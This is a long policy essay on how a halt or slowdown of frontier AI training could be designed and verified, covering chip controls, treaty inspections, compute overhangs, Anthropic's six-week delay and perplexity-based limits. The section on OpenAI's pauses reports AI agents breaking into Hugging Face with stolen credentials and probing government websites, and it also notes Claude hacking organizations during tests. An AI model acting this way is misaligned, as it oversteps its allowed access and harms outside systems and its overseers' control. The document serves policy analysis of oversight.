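The treaty wouldn't do much about stolen weights either. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is too little for the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, but the same model stored at one byte per weight would fit on 13 chips. The articles on training and chips don't require developers to guard their existing weights, and inspections would create new ways for weights to leak. The technical body could request copies of any model trained under its supervision. Those models would be fairly small, but foreign inspectors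 would also work in the data centers that run the most valuable ones. A company trying to reach SL4 or SL5 would have to treat the inspectors as possible spies. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

All of this assumes that existing models are safe enough to run without supervision. *The Closing Window* (2026), which outlines a similar halt, explains what would change if they weren't. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or confirm that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor clusters just big enough to run a dangerous model, possibly a few dozen chips. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. If Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI was already speeding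 up the development of its successors, the treaty would need these more intrusive inspections as well as a halt to training.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed building a halt to AI training into the chips. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint ran in English, three of them (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) argue that such a pause could last a decade or more.

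Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Training, unlike inference, requires the chip to calculate how each weight should change and store the new value. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs. Some designs would run only approved models, and stricter ones would have one model's weights built permanently into their circuits.

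Chips built for a single model already exist, but they sell poorly because a better model soon replaces the one they run. A pause would remove that problem. As single-model chips came into use, governments would retire the chips that can train models. Scientists could keep some of those in internationally supervised centers for work they declared openly.

The hardwired pause has a practical advantage over the draft treaty. An inspector in a data center full of ordinary chips has to keep checking what they are doing, perhaps for decades. If the chips can't train a frontier model, most of the inspection can take place at the factory. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case for stopping AI chip production altogether. Few companies could make the chips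 secretly, and inspectors could tell AI chips from the phone chips that some of the same factories produce. A total stop would leave fewer chips for hospitals or translation services, whereas the hardwired pause would keep supplying them.

The chips that already exist would make a halt difficult to enforce. According to Mint, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra. The world had about 20 million frontier AI chips by one count, so 200,000 would be 1% of the total. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might not last without a thorough enough census of these chips. They also warn that companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists.

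Training methods could improve in the meantime. If they kept improving threefold every year for ten years, the example run would need only

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which eight old H100s could do in a month. Progress would probably be slower without large training runs to test new ideas on. But AI agents running on millions of inference-only chips might help researchers find better methods, and ten years is a long time. The number makes a ban on research look less extreme than it first appears, even to someone who dislikes the idea.

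### What happens when a halt ends

The usual objection to a pause is that it may only postpone a larger jump in AI capabilities. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and the chips would keep getting faster. When the pause ended, a developer could train on all the hardware that had built up. Researchers call this a compute overhang.

Suppose the leading cluster becomes 2.5 times as powerful every year, roughly the recent pace. After a two-year pause it is

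2.5² = 6.25 times

as powerful as before. The 100,000-chip cluster has become the equivalent of 625,000 H100s. It can do the example run in 23 days instead of 145, or do a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the original time. If training methods have also improved threefold each year, the gain is about 56 times. A scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040. Five years at the same hardware growth would make the leading cluster nearly 100 times as powerful.

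The overhang also makes cheating faster while the pause lasts. If a secret project started at the beginning of a pause would need a year to match the best existing model, one started two years later would need only about two months, assuming its hardware improves at the same rate as everyone else's. Other governments would then have much less time to notice and respond, so a pause that was stable at first may become unstable even if everyone has complied so far.

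*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an overhang always makes a pause harmful. It separates the risk that accumulates while an AI model of a given capability is in use from the risk of each step to a more capable one. A pause while models are fairly safe adds little of the first kind of risk. The extra compute available afterwards lets developers move quickly through the more dangerous levels, so the world spends less time at each. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 units of risk while developers wait and avoids 0.20 later. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases total risk, because the model in use by then is more dangerous.

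This result assumes that taking a step twice as fast makes it only twice as dangerous per month, which supporters of a pause may not accept. If the danger per month more than doubles, catching up quickly could increase the total risk. The 12-month pause is a useful counterexample to the claim that an overhang cancels the benefit of every pause, but it gives little reassurance to someone who expects the first training run after a halt to be careless.

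Both designs try to limit what builds up:

| What could grow during a halt | Draft treaty | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Yearly production limits, if members want them | No new chips that can train |
| Speed of new chips | No research on better AI chips | Faster chips only for inference |
| Old chips | Stay in use under inspection | Leave service gradually |
| Training methods | No research on much better ones | Progress shortens the possible pause |

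The hardwired pause deals better with hardware because it would shrink the world's training capacity. The factories would remain and could presumably go back to making training-capable chips, but new chips would take months to produce and install, and everyone would see it happening. The draft treaty deals better with training methods. It also doesn't plan for companies to all resume training at once. The halt would end only after years of research had solved the problem of controlling AI, and development might then resume in one internationally monitored project. If members kept to that, no company could rush to use the accumulated chips.

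### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing prohibited uses of registered chips, tracking new chips, and finding old, undeclared chips. Finding undeclared chips is the weak point, but they expect the other two jobs to remain possible even under a low cap. Inspectors can shut down a registered data center as a last resort, and so few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production.

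A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Satellites can usually pick it out because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The detection limit of 10,000 comes from a single public study, in which a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit applies only when nobody is trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten say a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

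At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is roughly 130 times the cap in the draft treaty. Other proposals set higher caps, up to 10²⁷ FLOP in those by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, and the choice makes a great difference to what satellites can do:

| Cap on a training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
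|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty) | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a cap of 10²⁷, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to break it, but they can't enforce a cap of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and searches by each country's police. These methods should work well against a private company. A government that is hiding the chips won't search for them honestly, so the other members would need their own spies and the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

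Using sales records, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If governments track every new chip from the factory, finding the remaining chips gets no harder, because a hidden cluster can't grow and its chips eventually wear out.

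Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends catching them through whistleblower programs, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds based on memory as well as computing power.

A developer that broke the cap would still be far from building superintelligence. The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four years for the example run, unless its researchers also improved their methods in secret. A low cap therefore serves partly as a safety margin. Inspectors could miss a violation a hundred times over the limit and still have time to find it before the violator overtook the best existing models. A cap of 10²⁷ is easier to enforce but leaves no such margin, since it would allow even the example run of 5 × 10²⁶.

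AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes starting verification with American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, rather than with chips. The inspectors would have access to the companies' buildings and permission to read messages, work logs, code and computing records. This could begin without new technology, and it would be hard for a large company to deceive inspectors who read its messages. But the inspections wouldn't reveal a secret government cluster, and they would let a rival country's inspectors see the kind of algorithmic insights that RAND wants companies to guard.

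### One chip feature, three uses

A small secure processor with its own secret key could support chip controls, a treaty and weight security. The key lets the chip prove its identity and read messages meant only for it.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. If a chip sold to Malaysia always took too long to respond to a server there, it would warrant an inspection.

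The chip runs only while it has a valid license, which limits its use. A license for 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, for example, would last one H100 about a week at 40% of its top speed, after which the owner would need a new one. Counting operations doesn't show whether the chip is being used to train a model or to run one, so a regulator would also want limits on the connections between chips.

A developer can protect model weights by encrypting the file so that only approved chips can read it. A thief who copies the file cannot use it without one of those chips. A treaty body could use the same method to let chips run only approved models.

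| Use | What exists |
|---|---|
| Confirming location | Optional software that Nvidia had built by late 2025 |
| Limiting use | Counters for operations, but no working tamper-resistant meter |
| Encrypting weights | A confidential computing mode in the H100 and later chips |

Nvidia's location software relies on the same confidential computing features that protect data on the chip, so two of the three uses already share a basis. Both products are meant for customers who cooperate, and the H100's counters have the same weakness. Ansari points out that Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and that software can access them.

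Sturdier designs for limiting use have not been built. One would spread 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of it from working. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a single guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but makes everything depend on one part. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari published these figures, enough chips would be in place between late 2031 and the spring of 2034.

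A government with physical possession of a chip can probably break almost any protection eventually. Ansari therefore proposes requiring only that tampering leave traces an inspector can find, as with the seals on nuclear material. That standard seems right for a treaty with regular inspections. It is less useful for securing model weights, because detecting that someone has copied a model doesn't undo the theft.

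### Deterrence instead of a moratorium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose many of the same controls without a halt to training. They want governments to keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists and rogue states by tracking the chips and securing the weights. They don't expect a moratorium to hold, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger one, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating and continue training.

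"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on deterrence between the major powers. If one country tried to gain decisive control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking the data centers. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this plan, a developer could keep training larger models as long as its rivals didn't feel threatened enough to act.

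Scher and colleagues respond to plans like this paper's, though they don't name it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher objects that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to make AI safe. That objection doesn't quite apply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who also oppose a race for dominance, but two other replies do. First, keeping chips and weights away from terrorists doesn't help if a developer can't control its own model. Second, nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit based on how threatened rivals feel may come too late, whereas a FLOP limit applies before training starts.

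The draft treaty also addresses the complaint about verification, at least on paper, with separate articles on registering existing chips, tracking new ones and checking how their owners use them. If a country violated the treaty, members could escalate from sanctions to disabling its project. Both plans require good records of where the world's chips are, and both allow disabling someone else's data center as a last resort. They differ over whether governments should agree in advance on what would justify that.

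An agreed limit seems safer than an unspoken one if inspectors can enforce it. A Chinese general who sees a huge new cluster in Texas has to guess what it is for, and a wrong guess could start a war. Registering the site and placing an inspector inside would leave less to guess. Very strong weight security could make the guessing worse, because it would also keep out spies whose reports might have reassured the other side.

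Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, so they suggest building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could support much of that first stage. A government that took part in it would learn where more of the chips are, and could wait to decide on halting training until it knew whether the other side had been honest about its own chips.

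## Anthropic's delayed training run: a pause made to secure weights

In late 2026, Anthropic chose to delay a training run, mainly to gain time to protect its next model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). This very small pause covered one developer and one model, and it set no limit on chips or FLOP. The treaty drafts, by contrast, would stop all frontier training by controlling chips.

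### What Anthropic put off

Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

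The delay covered only one pretraining run, not all of Anthropic's research, and the company kept selling its existing models. The technology blog Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models and postponed the full internal use of another, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

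Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. It was also setting up tightly restricted computing clusters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the clusters as protection for the weights, while Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* mentions the models' designs, though the same clusters could protect both.

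Six weeks is long enough to fix software and reassign staff, but far too short for the measures at the top of RAND's scale, some of which require new data centers. There was a lot to fix, as the figure of 18,000 indicates, but one remaining vulnerability could matter more than all the others combined.

Delaying pretraining helps with security because thieves can't steal a model's weights before training creates them. When Anthropic does start training, better defenses will protect the weights. The delay doesn't directly protect the models Anthropic already has, although they benefit from the same security repairs.

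### From a promise to a choice

Anthropic's promise to pause, which Senator Sanders reminded it of, came from its 2023 scaling policy. The policy required the company's safeguards, including security, to keep up with its models. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety standards of biological laboratories. At the third level, a model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use a biological weapon. Anthropic then had to protect its code better and block dangerous answers, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). If it couldn't do so right away, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

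The policy had a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei gave them time for more tests. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new policy probably didn't require the November delay. Anthropic chose to delay, and it can more easily decide not to next time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents his company's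 voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared promises that companies can revise to early versions of a product. A company publishes a rough commitment, finds its flaws and improves it, because waiting for mature research could take decades. Karnofsky wanted critics to worry less about missing rigor and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. That is fair for a young field, but the revision of February 2026 is hard to see as an improvement, because it removed the policy's most demanding promise shortly before that promise might have applied.

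### OpenAI stopped after its agents got out

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026, each time after its AI agents had accessed systems they weren't supposed to. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this pause had "a real competitive cost". The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites. At the end of the month OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

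OpenAI had to stop its own models from getting out and attacking other people's computers, which could happen without any theft, while Anthropic mostly wanted to stop outsiders from breaking into its systems. Some defenses help with both problems, such as strictly limiting how much data a cluster can send to the outside world. That makes it harder for a thief to remove the weights and for an agent to reach the internet.

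Anthropic has had incidents too, and disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organizations during tests. If Amodei is right that neither these nor any other incidents caused the delay, Anthropic stopped before an accident forced it to, which is unusual in any industry. The drawback is that outsiders have less basis for judging when the delay should end. After a break-in, they can ask whether the company has fixed the fault, but Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic thinks its security is good enough.

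### A waiting period for new models

In the November essay, Amodei also proposed a law that would slow development without counting FLOP. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

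How much this slows a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build its next model with the old model's help, and keeps using the old model during the wait:

| Wait | Time to the next model if the new one doubles the speed of work | If it makes work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
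| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

If the new model doubles the speed of work, Anthropic's 14-day delay adds only a week. The effect today is probably smaller. METR spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of the company's own AI. That gain built up over several models, so each must have contributed less than a doubling.

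If work became ten times as fast, the same 14 days would double the time to the next model, and a 60-day wait would make it more than five times as long. The rule therefore slows AI development only slightly as long as AI contributes modestly to it, so someone who doubts that AI will ever improve itself rapidly could support the rule.

It is hard to decide what counts as building the next model, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody publishes a log of what the new model did during the 14 days. A law could have an inspector draw the line instead, but the inspector would still have to judge many doubtful cases.

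Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but gives no values for the thresholds. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, or it may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass.

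### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose three correct tokens had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Multiplied together, these make 10%, and the log-perplexity, the form OpenAI reports, is

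−ln(0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the scores of the company's models on its internal computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that researchers had long worked on. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The difference between a fluent chatbot and a model that can do research mathematics is apparently that small. Pachocki expects further jumps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

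Under his plan, developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for going below it is having a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold, because better pretraining methods would lower perplexity even if the FLOP stayed the same. A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop the run before it reaches the limit, whereas many capability tests need a finished model.

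The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it misses capabilities gained after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own data showed little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved up to late 2025.

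Companies' scores are also hard to compare because the companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief says the scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, held by someone they all trusted. Pachocki didn't set an initial limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he didn't say who would verify compliance.

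Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy on November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" but, like Pachocki, gave no number. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than have humans lose control over the future.

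OpenAI had suggested similar limits in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), saying that the leading developers might agree on a maximum annual rate of capability growth. It expected that tracking compute and energy would help an international agency enforce such rules. The 2026 statement keeps the limits on capability but does not mention compute.

### Domestic plans that do limit compute

A week after the July employees' letter, the AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Another would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. A company would have little reason to pass off ordinary research as safety work if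 its competitors got the results for free.

The minimum shares would severely limit training. The company with 300,000 H100s from the section on data centers would have to use 210,000 for customers and 75,000 for safety research, leaving 15,000 for making its models more capable. At the usual speed, those 15,000 chips perform 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would need about 965 days for the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 121 days on the 120,000 chips the company used for training before. No rule caps the size of the run, but the company would probably give up on it.

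The other two options don't limit compute. One would let companies use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. The other would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, with a ceiling of about 1% a month. The project calls that ceiling enormously high. Three companies at 1% a month would run a combined risk of about 30% in a year, if their risks are independent. The project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the ideal rule, because a company could move quickly when that was safe and would have to slow down when it wasn't. It also admits that such a rule would be easier than a simple compute limit for a government to misuse against a company it disliked.

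The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and colleagues work, is more cautious about pacing. Besides the thresholds for automated research described earlier, it recommends that Congress require companies to be more open about how they manage that research. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This would cover the period when a powerful model exists but the public doesn't know about it, which is also when its theft would be most damaging.

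| Proposal | What it restricts | Does it limit compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to build the next one | No |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | How well a model may predict text | No |
| AI Futures: pause | All frontier development | Yes, all of it goes to customers |
| AI Futures: minimum shares | Compute for more capable models | Yes, about 5% remains |
| AI Futures: older models only | Using recent models for AI research | No |
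| AI Futures: risk ceiling | Estimated risk per month | No |
| Institute for Progress | The riskiest research, above a threshold | Only if companies move chips away from it |

All of these would need inspectors inside the companies, or at least reliable reports from them.

### Could anyone check the dates?

Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining or when it does start, so the Tech Trenches essay calls the delay "a pause you cannot see". The best public evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, more than a month before the essay. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft.

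Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also shows that security was a reason from the beginning, since it mentioned theft before Amodei wrote his public essay. It doesn't show how firm the November date was. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay barely slowed its work.

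Records of chip use could answer part of this. Six weeks on a cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 100 million chip-hours, which would cost $200 million at the price assumed earlier and provide about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company wouldn't leave that much compute unused. A large pretraining run ties up tens of thousands of linked chips on one job for weeks, so a log of jobs would show whether one started in November under another name. Logs from September and October would show whether an earlier run had just ended.

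Finding out what the company had meant to do requires reading plans and chip reservations from before the decision, because no log can show it. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could read them. METR was working inside Anthropic until three days after the prospectus came out, so it may have had the chance to see the old schedule. But its report was about the speed of progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi complains that evaluators haven't received the full access Amodei promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

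Amodei seems to accept that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on Anthropic's own account. In September he wrote of its published safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Brittney Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The obvious remedy is for Anthropic to let METR or another evaluator confirm the training run's original date, its actual date and the security work done in between. These facts wouldn't much help anyone trying to steal the weights, and the company could easily do this in January.

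### What six weeks cost against rivals

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined whether the United States would lose its lead to China if it slowed down. It estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

The smaller number comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares models' public release dates. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so the author thinks the true lead is about two months longer. The larger number is based on compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that lead. ChinaTalk suspects that followers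 gain somewhat more than that, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy ideas that others have already tested.

These estimates have a few weak points. Nobody has directly measured how much distillation helps, and the estimated value of a compute advantage comes from past trends. They also assume that Chinese developers don't find better methods any faster than American developers with more chips. This is still an assumption, though ChinaTalk gives good reasons for it, such as the number of experiments a larger cluster allows.

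If the numbers are roughly right, slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American companies would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This seems right for moderate restrictions. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Cutting the compute for development to an eighth, as in the example of the minimum shares, would remove three of the four doublings and leave a lead of about three months, even before accounting for distillation. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, while Scher and colleagues estimated six months.

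Anthropic's six-week delay is tiny by comparison. It is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, even if waiting longer for a model to copy doesn't slow them down. OpenAI and Google threaten Anthropic's own position more because they are much closer. Against a rival three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

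A delay to improve security can even protect a lead, because a single theft may wipe it out. If Anthropic is seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, and there is a 50% chance that theft of the new model erases that lead, it can expect to keep 3.5 months on average. Waiting six weeks cuts the lead to about 5.6 months, so the company breaks even if the extra security lowers the chance of theft to 37.5%. The 50% is invented, and a thief without enough chips wouldn't fully catch up. A company with weak defenses could plausibly improve that much in six weeks, but one that already keeps out everyone except the best intelligence services probably couldn't.
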